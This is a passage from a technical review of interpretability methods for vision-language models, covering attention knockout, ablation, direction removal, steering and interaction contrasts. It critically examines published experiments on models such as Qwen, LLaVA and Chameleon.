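| Instruction | 5–9% |
| First option | 15–25% |
| Second option | 11–18% |
| Instruction and both options | 19–26% |
| Response | 3–8% |

The response's direct access to the video contributed little to accuracy once the prompt was cut off from the video. On spatial pairs, Qwen's accuracy was 67% with the video and 54% without it. Blocking the instruction and both options from attending to the video reduced accuracy to 55%, even though the response could still attend to it. On causal pairs, the same block reduced accuracy from 81% to about 66%, compared with 62% without the video. LLaVA-OneVision lost a similar share of the video's benefit.

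This result may be specific to the format, because the model can judge both sentences against the video before the response begins, whereas an open question provides no sentences to judge. The temporal pairs are also hard to interpret. Both models scored below chance on them (43–44%) when Testa and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full sentences, but scored 73–77% when asked for the letter of the correct option. Part of the problem seems to be a bias towards certain time expressions. When the correct sentence contained "while", the models preferred it only 13–17% of the time.

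Testa and colleagues also report that the effects on spatial and causal pairs emerge mainly in the middle and late layers. They blocked all layers at once and used the logit lens to read the preference at each depth, so their curves show where the effect of blocking appears in the model's vocabulary predictions, not where information passes from the video to the text tokens. Their result therefore does not necessarily conflict with the early stages in the LLaVA models. Locating where the information passes would require a separate knockout at each depth.

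### A small effect on a route in use

A knockout may have little effect because the information has already moved. If attention has copied the colour from the image to the word "strawberry" by layer 15, blocking that attention at layer 20 has no effect. Sweeping the knockout through the earlier layers controls for this, since blocking attention before the copying is complete should have an effect.

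Another possibility is that the model has a second route. Salazar and colleagues tested this by blocking routes in every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on photographs.

| Task | From image to last position | From image to question | From question to last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Judging a spatial relation | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
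| Locating an object in the picture | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

For naming objects, patching suggests that the model uses the direct route from the image to the last position, although the blocking results alone make that route look unused. Salazar and colleagues replaced the question states in every layer with those from a run with a picture of a different object, and left the image states unchanged. The model still named the object in its own picture in 97% of cases with photographs and in all cases with drawn shapes. The question states therefore did not determine the answer in the normal run, but the model could also answer without the direct route.

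Salazar and colleagues ran a further experiment that reconciles the two results. They replaced the picture with noise and inserted the hidden states of the question's words from a run with the original photograph. The model then named 82% of the objects correctly, so those states did contain the object's identity. The researchers conclude that the model normally reads the image directly and falls back on the text when it can't. Similar compensation is known from text-only models.

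The negligible effect of blocking the image from the last position in the LLaVA models therefore can't rule out the direct account. It shows that those models can answer when the direct route is blocked in any one window of layers. Patching the image states with those of a conflicting picture would show whether the later layers use them when nothing is blocked. A second control would be to block both routes at once. If accuracy collapses only when both are blocked, each route can replace the other. This test could still miss a third route. Blocking the question from the last position hardly affected spatial relations, and Salazar and colleagues suggest that the information may have passed through the formatting tokens around the question, which they had not blocked.

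The question's format and the type of image also affect which route a model uses. In the patching experiments, Qwen3-VL-4B named objects by the direct route when the question was open, but relied partly on the question's words when the prompt listed the possible answers. Rephrasing the question without changing its format did not have this effect. To locate an object, the model used the direct route with simple drawn shapes and the text route with photographs.

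These findings help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Half of Zhang and colleagues' question types list options, and others require the model to relate two objects. Both features favour the text route. Neo and colleagues reported a direct route for questions that are mostly open, such as what a person is holding. "What colour is the strawberry?" is also open and concerns a single object, so the direct route is somewhat more likely, although neither study settles this.

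### When the answer is longer than a word

A model that writes a paragraph can attend to the image again for each new word. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs and blocked attention to the image from either the prompt or the generated words. GPT-4 listed the objects in the descriptions written with and without blocking, and the researchers scored the overlap with F1, which is 1 when the lists match and 0 when they share nothing. Because GPT-4 didn't match objects perfectly, even descriptions with almost no disruption scored about 0.8.

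When the generated words could not attend to the image in any layer, F1 fell to 0.4. The descriptions still named the main objects, such as a pigeon or a cat in a sink, but left out a bagel and a tube of toothpaste. Since the prompt was the same for every photograph, the hidden states of the prompt's words must have contained some information from the image. The omissions suggest that the model normally gets such details directly from the image while generating the description.

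Allowing attention to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network, brought F1 back to 0.75–0.81. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 4 to 20 carried most of the information. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the early layers contribute little, whereas Zhang and colleagues found their largest drop there. This conflict is smaller than it appears, because Zhang and colleagues' early drop was small in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their wide early windows also overlap with the layers that Kaduri and colleagues left unblocked.

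*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* compares short and long answers more cleanly, because it varies the form of the answer while keeping the pictures and questions the same. Qwen2.5-VL-32B counted objects in synthetic scenes and photographs, answering either immediately or after up to 120 words of written reasoning. When the answer positions could not attend to the image but the question's words could, immediate answers lost no accuracy, while answers with written reasoning became less accurate. On 50 synthetic scenes, accuracy with written reasoning fell by 24 to 28 percentage points, depending on how the researchers batched the runs.

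The loss disappeared when the researchers kept the instruction to reason but made the model begin with the answer, so the instruction itself was not responsible. In the synthetic scenes, blocking the image after 32 generated words or word pieces caused about two thirds as much loss as blocking it after one, and blocking it after 64 caused little. If the prompt listed the colours of the objects, the model no longer needed the image. A list of the same objects without their colours did not have this effect.

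When the 64-layer model answered immediately, the depth at which it finished transferring the necessary information from the image to the question's words varied with the task. Blocking those words from attending to the image from layer 44 onwards had no effect for the synthetic scenes. For the photographs, blocking had no effect even when it started at about layer 24.

### Missing information or a broken run

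A large effect can also be ambiguous, because a knockout can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. When Kaduri and colleagues stopped the prompt's words from attending to the image in every layer, F1 fell to zero. The generated words could still attend to the image, but instead of a description the model produced apologies for being unable to see images, sometimes repeating "I'm sorry" over and over. The researchers take the drop in F1 as confirmation that the prompt's words hold a compressed description of the image, but the unfamiliar state could also explain it.

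The model may have failed because it lacked the compressed description, or because the prompt's states resembled those of a conversation without an image and triggered a refusal. Blocking connections does not always break the model, which still wrote good descriptions when they were blocked in three quarters of its layers. Even so, the F1 of 0.4 is better evidence than the score of zero that the prompt's states contain visual information, because it comes from correct statements about the picture.

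*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* contains a similar warning. On one set of scenes, the researchers blocked the question tokens from attending to the image, let at most the first 32 answer tokens attend to it, and blocked all later ones. Every response was "0". They treat this as a recurring failure of the generated text, not as a measure of how much visual information remained.

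As a control for disruption, they also replaced the keys and values at the image's positions with those from an edited scene in which a different count was correct. If the replacement merely disrupted the model, its wrong answers should be scattered across different counts. Instead, they shifted towards the count in the edited scene, but only when the replacement was made before the model had written the colours it needed. Recolouring an object that was irrelevant to the question changed accuracy by only 1.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. In the corresponding knockouts, blocking the image lowered accuracy by 16.7 points before the model wrote the colours and had no effect afterwards. Because the two interventions agree, the loss probably came from missing visual content.

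Whether the model still needs the image evidently depends on the question's hidden states as well as the text already generated. The researchers replayed the same 64 generated tokens with the question either able or unable to attend to the image, then blocked the image for the rest of the answer. With text from runs where the question could attend to the image, the loss was 6 points if the question could also attend to it in the replay and 14 points if it couldn't.

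InternVL3-14B also lost accuracy only when it reasoned in writing. But the effect of the question's access to the image faded as the model wrote its answers, whereas the effect persisted in Qwen. The researchers used only Qwen and synthetic scenes for the replay, the replacement of image content and the knockouts timed to the written colours.

### When sound and picture compete

In models that process both sound and video, one source can substitute for the other. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) blocked the words generated by Qwen2.5-Omni-3B from attending to either the audio or the video in windows of nine layers. They used 500 clips, half with the original soundtrack and half with one from another clip. A language model scored how well each description matched the reference captions.

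When the soundtrack matched the video, blocking the audio reduced the quality of sound descriptions by only about 10%. The model may barely use the audio, or it may guess the sounds from the picture. Mismatched clips help distinguish these explanations because the picture no longer indicates what the recording contains. With these clips, blocking the audio reduced the quality of sound descriptions by up to about 50%, and blocking the video reduced the quality of visual descriptions by about 40%. Both effects were strongest in the last layers.

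This late transfer is consistent with the early stages in the LLaVA models, because the experiments blocked different words. Zhang and colleagues saw early drops when they blocked the question's words. Selvakumar and colleagues blocked only the generated words, so their experiment doesn't show how much information from the sound had already reached the prompt's words.

Blocking the video in the last layers also improved the sound descriptions of mismatched clips, by roughly 50% in relative terms. Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that visual information suppresses audio in those layers. However, removing the video also gives the audio a larger share of the attention, because the remaining weights are renormalised. The improvement could come from that extra weight as well as from the absence of misleading pictures. Setting the video's weights to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the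 others, would remove the video while keeping the weight on the audio unchanged in the blocked layers.

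## Removing components and shifting directions in the hidden states

Ablation replaces what an attention head or MLP adds to the hidden state with a value that carries no information about the current input. The experimenter then checks which abilities the model has lost. Experimenters can also ablate a single direction in the hidden state. Attention knockout, by contrast, leaves a component's output in place and stops certain positions from using it. Steering shifts the hidden state along a direction, or towards a point, to test whether the output changes accordingly.

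### Zero, average or random values

The simplest way to remove a component is to replace its output with zero. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over many inputs. Resampling ablation uses its output on a randomly chosen input, which amounts to activation patching with a random donor. The three methods can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

Suppose a head writes 6 to the last position when the strawberry is blue and 4 when it is yellow. Later layers subtract 5, and a positive result means "blue" while a negative one means "yellow".

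| Replacement | Head's output | Result, blue strawberry | Result, yellow strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 4 | +1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Average | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random input | 6 or 4 | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |

After zero ablation the model always answers "yellow", so its accuracy would fall to zero on blue strawberries and stay the same on yellow ones. This happens because zero ablation removes the constant 5, which later layers rely on, along with the colour. Mean ablation keeps the constant and leaves the model undecided. But the head never produces a 5 on a real input, so a later component that responds only to values near 4 or 6 would fail for that reason alone. Resampling avoids this problem for a single head, and the model is then right half the time for each colour.

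Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, compared ways of suppressing or replacing the outputs of attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They split 1,409 visual reasoning questions into 5,744 smaller ones and labelled each with one of eight functions, such as recognising objects or doing arithmetic. They trained a probe on every attention head to predict the function, and treated the best 10% of heads for each function as its functional heads. They then either scaled these heads' outputs to nearly zero or replaced them with average or random outputs from questions about a different function. The table shows the remaining accuracy on three of the functions.

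| Function | Nearly zero | Average | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing colour, shape and position | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Recalling knowledge from language | 57% | 10% | 13% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 2% | 37% | 17% |

The researchers describe the replacements as consistent with the near-zero results. The results do agree for basic vision, but the near-zero test makes the recall heads look much less important than the other two tests do, and the mathematics heads look more important. Part of the difference may come from the choice of donor questions. A replacement averaged over questions about another function adds a signal of its own, which may push the model towards the wrong kind of answer.

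### One token after the image

Some experiments target a token position instead of a component. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a single token carries the image's content in models trained from scratch on both images and text. It compared two such models, Chameleon and Emu3, with four that started from a pretrained language model. In all six, an end-of-image token separates the image from the text that follows.

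In the middle and late layers of Chameleon-7B, the last token of the image itself receives 66–86% of the text's attention to the image part of the sequence. But the researchers found almost no similarity between the hidden states at that token for pictures of the same kind of object. They did find this similarity at the end-of-image token, so choosing a token by attention alone would have led them to the wrong one.

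They then stopped the text from attending either to the end-of-image token or to all the image tokens before it. They call this ablation, although it is technically a knockout. The scores come from 2,000 examples per dataset.

| Model | Blocked from the text | Questions (VQAv2) | Captions (MS-COCO) | Object prompts (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
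| | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | Nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Chameleon fits the hypothesis best. When it had to name an object, blocking 1,024 image tokens made no difference, while blocking the one token after them removed almost all of its performance. In Emu3 that token is less of a bottleneck, and on questions the image tokens mattered more. LLaVA's score of 0.00 on questions is suspiciously low, because VQAv2 contains many yes/no questions and a model guessing without the picture should score higher. The knockout probably disrupted the model as well as depriving it of visual information.

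Patching supports the result for Chameleon. Serra and colleagues replaced the state at the end-of-image token with one from a picture of another animal and had the model complete "This animal is a". The patch changed the preferred animal in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but had no measurable effect in LLaVA. Chameleon's end-of-image token therefore passes tests of both necessity and sufficiency for naming the main animal in a picture.

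This adds a route that neither account of the blue strawberry includes. The route passes through a formatting token that is not part of the picture or the question. Because of the causal mask, that token can hold only a general summary of the picture, so the model must still select the strawberry's colour over the lemon's at a later position.

The architecture doesn't require this route, since a model fine-tuned with the token masked came close to its normal scores without the token. Janus and VILA-U also generate images, but they started from pretrained language models and showed LLaVA's pattern, so generating images is not sufficient to create the bottleneck. Only two models were trained from scratch, too few to determine which aspect of their training creates it.

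### Heads that attend to the picture

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue that PaliGemma-3B first processes the text and retrieves visual information only in its last layers. As part of their evidence, they ranked attention heads by their average attention to image tokens and suppressed the highest-ranked ones. Their method specifies suppressing the top 5, 20 and 50 heads, but they report ratings for the top 5, 10 and 20. Another vision-language model rated the outputs.

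| Heads suppressed | Captions judged accurate | Answers judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

With 50 heads suppressed, the captions relied heavily on generic phrases. The researchers conclude that removing these heads degrades accuracy, but their ratings show this only for captions. Question answering was as accurate without the top 20 heads as with them. The rise to 72% is only a handful of answers, given 100 to 200 examples. The questions may have needed less visual detail than the captions did, or the ranking may have missed the important heads, because a head can attend strongly to the image and still add very little to the hidden state.

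A patching result in the same study is weaker support than it appears. Shanbhag and colleagues overwrote states in the last three layers (15–17) with states from layers 2–4. This barely changed the output distribution at the image positions (a divergence of 0.20) but changed it enormously at the text positions (34.23). The text positions include the last position, whose final state determines the next token, so overwriting that state at the end of the network was bound to ruin the output. Image states after the last layer can't affect the next token.

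### Selective harm and double dissociation

The 17-point loss on captions would be stronger evidence that the removed heads matter for captions if removing 20 random heads caused a smaller loss. Jiang and colleagues ran this kind of control in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Removing the heads for basic vision left 13% accuracy on basic vision, compared with 71% after removing the same number of random heads. For mathematics, accuracy was 0% after removing the mathematics heads and 66% after removing random ones.

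A random control shows that the chosen heads matter more than average, but not that they serve the function in question. Heads required for producing any coherent sentence would pass the same test. Selective harm is therefore more informative than general harm. If the model can no longer do mathematics but can still name colours, the removal didn't just disable the model as a whole.

Removing a component can harm one task and spare another simply because the first task is harder. Suppose task A requires a general competence of 8, task B requires 5, and the removal lowers the model's competence from 10 to 7. The model then fails A and passes B, even though the removed component had no specific role in A. A double dissociation, in which one removal harms A and spares B while another harms B and spares A, rules out this explanation. A loss of general competence can't produce both results, because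 a loss large enough to make the model fail the easier task would also make it fail the harder one.

Lietzow and colleagues' experiments on recoloured objects show such a pattern, though they did not present it that way. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, zeroing the heads they found by changing the question mainly disrupted answers from memory, while zeroing the heads they found by changing the picture mainly disrupted answers from the picture.

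Jiang and colleagues also removed the heads for one function and tested another. Removing a function's own heads impaired it more than removing those for a different function, which supports some specialisation, although 18% of the functional heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B served more than one function. The effects were much less selective in their test of multi-step reasoning. Removing the heads for any of five earlier functions, such as recalling facts or recognising objects, lowered accuracy on later steps by 27 to 83 points. They interpret this as a hierarchy in which later functions build on earlier ones. General damage to the model would produce the same pattern, particularly since the model had to continue from its own earlier answers.

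The effects also varied greatly between models on other benchmarks. Removing the object-recognition heads reduced Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, from 54% to 7%. The other five models' accuracy changed by at most 3 points, and rose in two. Removing the mathematics heads lowered InternVL3-8B's accuracy on arithmetic questions about pictures from 93% to 13%, but raised InternVL3-2B's from 20% to 29%. The paper reports a significant drop in all models, which is inconsistent with these figures.

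### Removing a single direction

Removing a whole head takes away everything it writes. To remove something more specific, an experimenter can choose a direction $v$ of length 1 and subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the state's entire component along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. If $v$ separates blue from yellow, the state loses that colour information but can keep the shape and location.

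In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking*, Zhang and colleagues used this method to test whether models draw on visual training even when the input is only text. For each of ten model configurations, they computed a vision-language axis, the average text state minus the average image state, and removed it while the model read text. In Chameleon-7B, removing the axis at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on judging whether a series of steps leads back to the start, and raised it by 5.6 points on evaluating Boolean expressions. In a control over the first eight layers, they removed random directions instead, scaled to remove the same amount of each state. The average gap between the two tasks was −1.9 points for the random directions and 15.2 for the axis.

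The researchers call this a double dissociation, but they compared the effect of only one removal on two tasks, so a difference in task difficulty could still explain the result in principle. Their results for Janus-Pro-7B come closer to a true double dissociation. This model has separate pathways for understanding and generating images, and each yields its own axis.

| Task | Generation axis removed | Understanding axis removed |
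|---|---|---|
| Naming shapes from drawing commands | −16.0 points | 0.0 |
| Working out when someone was free | −1.3 | −13.3 |
| Following steps back to the start | −28.7 | −24.0 |

In the first two rows, each removal did more harm to a different task, as a double dissociation requires. However, these tasks were selected from 27, and the two removals did similar harm on the navigation task, which is central to the paper's argument.

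Removing the standard axis harmed spatial tasks more than symbolic ones in nine of the ten configurations. In the tenth, Chameleon-30B, seven methods based on embeddings, artificial inputs or probes showed no selective effect along an image-text direction. The researchers then estimated the axis from images processed by the model's own image tokeniser. Removing this version in layers 12–23 reduced navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0% but left Boolean accuracy almost unchanged. The earlier methods therefore failed because they estimated the direction poorly, which could also explain other null results of this kind.

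The critical layers vary with the architecture. They are early in Chameleon-7B (layer 5 of 32) and in the dense Qwen3-VL models (layers 3–8), and late in Liquid (layer 27) and in BAGEL and Janus-Pro (layers 21–28). Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model learned to process images. Liquid, for example, is a language model that was later fine-tuned on images. But the critical layers differ even between the two sizes of Chameleon.

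The "nine of ten" result combines different tasks. Removing the axis from Qwen3-VL-8B hardly affected navigation, so the researchers relied on questions about coloured objects for the Qwen3-VL models. Chameleon-7B answered only 42% of the yes/no navigation questions correctly before the removal, which is below chance, so some of its loss may reflect a change in how it words its answers. The clearest evidence comes from questions about what a scene looks like from another viewpoint. Removing the axis reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the easier version of these questions from 59% to 27%, though the model still gave complete answers nearly every time. In Qwen3-VL-32B, removing the axis also reduced accuracy on recalling colours and materials from a description, from 100% to 29%, so the axis was no longer specifically spatial.

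It is less clear whether the direction comes from visual training. Chameleon's axis had almost no effect in the text-only LLaMA-7B, which the researchers take as a sign that multimodal training introduced it. But Chameleon's developers trained it from scratch, so there is no reason to expect its directions to line up with LLaMA's, and almost any direction from Chameleon would probably have no effect in LLaMA. The comparison is better for Qwen2.5-VL, which was developed from a text-only model. Its axis also had a selective effect of 18.5 points in the text-only model, so at least part of the mechanism predates visual training.

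Projection removal also shares a weakness with zero ablation, because it sets the amount along $v$ to zero even if the usual amount is far from zero. In BAGEL's generation pathway, the axis accounts for 47–58% of the squared length of the hidden states, but only 0.4–3.2% once the average state is subtracted. Most of what the removal takes away is therefore the same for every input. Setting the projection to its average instead would show whether the model needs the part that varies. The removal also lowered BAGEL's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, by 53.6 points, so the harm wasn't confined to spatial reasoning.

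### Directions a probe can read and directions the model needs

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the same models. In Chameleon-7B, a probe on the full hidden state distinguished the navigation task from the Boolean task with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, because the two tasks use different words. The effect of removal was far more localised. In one run, removing the axis at layer 5 lowered the navigation score by 13.2 points, while removing it at layer 20 did not lower it.

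In Qwen3-VL-8B, a state's position along the axis at layer 8 identified the task with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. This probe result would suggest that the axis matters little, but removing it at that layer lowered accuracy on coloured objects by 75.7 points and left the control task intact. In BAGEL's understanding pathway, probe accuracy along the axis was 73%, but removing the axis caused no selective harm.

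These probes predicted which task the model was processing, whereas the removals tested how well it performed. A direction could be essential to spatial reasoning without distinguishing the two tasks, so some disagreement between the methods is unsurprising. The researchers therefore also used probes within the navigation task to predict whether the final location was ahead of or behind the start. Probe accuracy was 83–90% across the ten configurations, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. It reached 90% for Emu3, although the model itself answered only 12–18% of the same questions correctly. The researchers interpret this as the model having information that it fails to use.

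However, the probe may have picked up only which direction words occurred in the prompt, rather than a location the model had computed. In most of the models, it worked best at the first layer, before the network could have followed the steps.

### Steering towards a concept

The additive form of steering gives every chosen hidden state the same push, $h'=h+\alpha v$. Interpolation moves each state part of the way towards a fixed point $\mu$:

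$$x'=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ leaves the hidden states unchanged, and setting $\alpha=1$ replaces the state at every steered position with $\mu$. If $\mu$ is the average over all inputs, this replacement is the same as mean ablation of the hidden state. If $\mu$ is the average of states related to strawberries, the replacement inserts that concept.

In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) used interpolation to steer image and text positions separately. They sorted the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B into 8,192 clusters per layer and used the cluster centres as targets. Some clusters contained mostly image states and others mostly text states. A language model rated the output from 0 to 2 for both fluency and closeness to the concept, and the score combined the two ratings.

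At layer 8 of LLaVA, moving image positions towards image clusters scored 1.31, and moving them towards text clusters scored 1.24. Moving text positions towards image clusters scored 0.92. Later layers could use the centre of a text cluster at the image positions, even though image and text states still appeared separate at layer 8, where no cluster really mixed the two. Separate clusters therefore don't imply that the rest of the network needs a different code for each modality.

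The test favoured steering in several ways. The picture was a uniform grey, so steering at the image positions did not have to override real visual content. For each cluster, Kachko and colleagues reported the best of 15 strengths, up to $\alpha=0.8$, where only a fifth of the original state remains. They also selected the best strength for the competing methods, which did far worse (0.09 and 0.23 in the image-to-image case). Human raters, who judged 80 outputs, gave the method a median of 1.64, compared with 1.43 for asking the model to discuss the concept. These results show what later layers can read from a position, which may differ from the information a real picture produces there.

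Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used additive steering to compare four kinds of visual concept in six models. They computed each vector as the average difference in hidden states between 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without it, then added it at one layer at a time. At the best layer, the model named the concept in 75% of cases for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract ideas such as justice. Steering worked in only a few layers for objects and across a wider range for abstract ideas. They conclude that models store objects locally and abstract ideas across the network. That conclusion is uncertain because the success rate for abstract ideas was low, and a weak vector that is equally ineffective at almost every layer would also produce an even spread.

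The effect of a shift also depends on its strength. Shifting by five times the natural strength worked well in the middle layers, but success fell sharply in the last layers, where the shift overwhelmed everything else the model needed to write a sentence.

Deng and colleagues also subtracted the vectors. The models then mentioned the objects less often, although the internal score for the object's name rose steeply in the deeper layers. The researchers suggest that cross-attention keeps supplying information about the object from the image and overcompensates for the loss. That can't be literally right, because the tested models place image tokens in the sequence and have no cross-attention layers, though ordinary attention to the image positions could have a similar effect. Subtraction also doesn't establish the paper's claim that the model needs the vector. If a state has 3 units along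 the direction and the experimenter subtracts 5, the result is −2, which pushes the state in the opposite direction instead of removing the component.

Steering along a direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose the answer depends on the sum of two hidden-state coordinates. On every ordinary input, the first is +1 for blue and −1 for yellow, and the second is 0. Adding −2 to the second coordinate changes the answer from "blue" to "yellow". But the model never stores colour in that coordinate, so removing it would change nothing.

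Adding a direction can also change the content of a model's output without improving its reasoning. Deng and colleagues derived a vector from geometry diagrams with and without auxiliary lines, the extra lines drawn to solve a problem. Adding this vector to the hidden states raised the scores of words like "parallel" but not of words like "extend", and did not reliably improve the models' answers. The best-performing model gained only 1.6 points.

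At layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the vision-language axis lowered accuracy by 75.7 points, but adding to it or amplifying it changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model already uses the signal as fully as it can. They also removed the axis at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, then tried to repair the damage by shifting the hidden states along it at layer 6. This restored 8.0 of the 13.2 lost points, but shifts of the same size along 22 random directions restored 6.8 on average.

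## Testing whether the two signals are combined or merely both present

A model combines an image and text if the image's effect on the answer depends on the text, and detecting that dependence requires an experiment that varies both. Ablating visual states and textual states separately can show that each affects the answer, but not that the model combines them. For example, one attention head might add 2 to the score for "blue" because the strawberry in the picture is blue, while another adds 1 because the prompt mentions the word. Both heads affect the score, but each would contribute the same amount without the other.

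### The interaction contrast

Let $m(a,b)$ be a logit difference, such as that of "blue" over "green". Set $a=1$ if the visual content comes from the donor run and $a=0$ if it comes from the recipient run, and define $b$ the same way for the textual content. Four runs then exchange both kinds of content, only one of them, or neither. The interaction contrast is

$$I=m(1,1)-m(1,0)-m(0,1)+m(0,0)$$

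$I$ is the effect of swapping the visual content when the text comes from the donor, minus the effect of the same swap when the text comes from the recipient. If the two signals simply add, these effects are equal and $I=0$.

| Content exchanged | Additive | Conjunctive | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Visual only | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Textual only | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
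| $I$ | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The first column fits the two heads above. For an example of the conjunctive column, suppose both pictures show a strawberry beside a grey cup. The strawberry is blue in the donor's picture and grey in the recipient's. The donor's question asks about the strawberry, and the recipient's asks about the cup. "Blue" is the correct answer only when the donor's picture is paired with the donor's question. The redundant column describes the OR circuit, in which either signal is enough.

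Removing one signal at a time can't replace the full design. In the conjunctive case, removing either signal from the donor run lowers the margin by 3 points. The drop is the same in an additive model where the margin is 6 with both signals, 3 with either one alone and 0 with neither. Distinguishing the two cases requires the run with neither signal.

A model can't solve some tasks by adding separate contributions from the picture and the question. Suppose one picture shows a blue strawberry and a green cup, the other swaps the colours, and the question asks for the colour of one of the objects. A model that answers all four combinations correctly might have margins of 3, −3, −3 and 3, which give $I=12$. Neither the picture nor the question favours a colour by itself, so correct answers to all four prove that the model combines them, but don't show where it does so.

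### The scale matters

With only two candidate answers, the additive margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 0.953, 0.881, 0.731 and 0.500. The contrast is now

$$0.953-0.881-0.731+0.500\approx-0.16$$

The same runs look additive in logits and partly redundant in probabilities, because a probability has little room to rise as it approaches 1.

Logits are the more natural scale because components add their outputs to the hidden state and the output layer is linear. However, the final normalisation divides the state by its size, so one contribution slightly changes the effect of another. A small non-zero contrast in logits is therefore weak evidence that the model combines the two signals.

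Larger contrasts can depend on the scale too. Margins of 4, 1, 1 and 0 give $I=2$, but their square roots give $I=0$. The conjunctive pattern is safer because the picture has no effect with one question and a positive effect with the other, and no strictly increasing rescaling can make those effects equal.

### Earlier tests on whole inputs

Researchers applied this idea to inputs before they applied it to hidden states. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model additive if its scores have the form $f(t,v)=f_T(t)+f_V(v)$ for text $t$ and image $v$. Their method runs every text in a test set with every image, including mismatched pairs, and computes the closest additive approximation:

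$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_i,v_j)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_j,v_i)-\hat\mu$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average over all $N^2$ pairs. With two texts and two images, the approximation misses each score by exactly $I/4$ in size.

On two question-answering datasets designed to require both image and text, removing the interactions between them lowered the accuracy of LXMERT, an early vision-language transformer, from 70.3% to 40.5% (VQA2) and from 60.3% to 41.0% (GQA). On six of seven other tasks, including predicting the sentiment of tweets and the popularity of Reddit posts, the best model did essentially as well without the interactions. Some of these models had beaten a linear baseline, which would ordinarily suggest that they were using interactions.

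However, unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the scores are additive. Hessel and Lee point out that with one yes/no feature per modality, additive models can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible logical functions. These include AND, which only requires a threshold on the sum. Their test therefore detects interactions that improve accuracy but can miss others in the logits. *MultiViz* (2022) instead tests for interactions using the second derivative of the output with respect to one feature from each modality, which is zero everywhere for an additive model.

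In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) removed one modality and measured how well five early models predicted masked parts of the other. Without the image, performance on masked words fell by up to 25%. Without the text, the error in predicting an object's category rose by only 1–10%. They concluded that the models used vision for language much more than language for vision, and suspected that noisy object labels in training partly explained this. The test shows that the models depend on the other modality, but not that they combine the two signals, because an additive model would show the same losses.

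*SynCo* (Yarici and AlRegib, 2026) later used a related subtraction for training. It predicts a model's combined representation linearly from its representations of the separate inputs, then trains specifically on the remainder. Yarici and AlRegib acknowledge that the remainder can still contain information from a single modality in non-linear form. For the same reason, finding such a remainder in a hidden state would not by itself prove that the model had combined the two signals.

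### Four runs on hidden states

No published study appears to run the full two-by-two design on the hidden states of a vision-language model. One version would use donor and recipient runs that differ in both picture and question, with the image placed before the question. At a chosen layer, the experimenter would replace the recipient's states with the donor's at the image positions, at all later positions, at both, or at neither. Replacing both gives the later layers the same states as in the donor run, so it must reproduce the donor's answer. The new information comes from the two runs that replace only one set of states.

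Exchanging states before the first layer gives the same contrast as exchanging the inputs. Once the later positions hold the finished answer, exchanging them alone has the full effect, exchanging the image states has none, and the contrast is zero. Measuring the contrast at each layer would therefore show how long the later positions still depend non-additively on the image states. But the contrast would also reach zero if the model had copied the colours of both the strawberry and the cup to the positions of the question's words without yet selecting one. Detecting that would require exchanging the colours and the request separately within those positions.

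The exchanges in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* have a similar structure. In Qwen2-VL, exchanging hidden states at all positions flipped 25 more answers per 100 than the image-only and text-only exchanges did in total. But both runs had the same question, so this difference can't be evidence of how the model combines the picture with the question. It could arise even if the effects simply add, because an answer flips only when their sum crosses a threshold.

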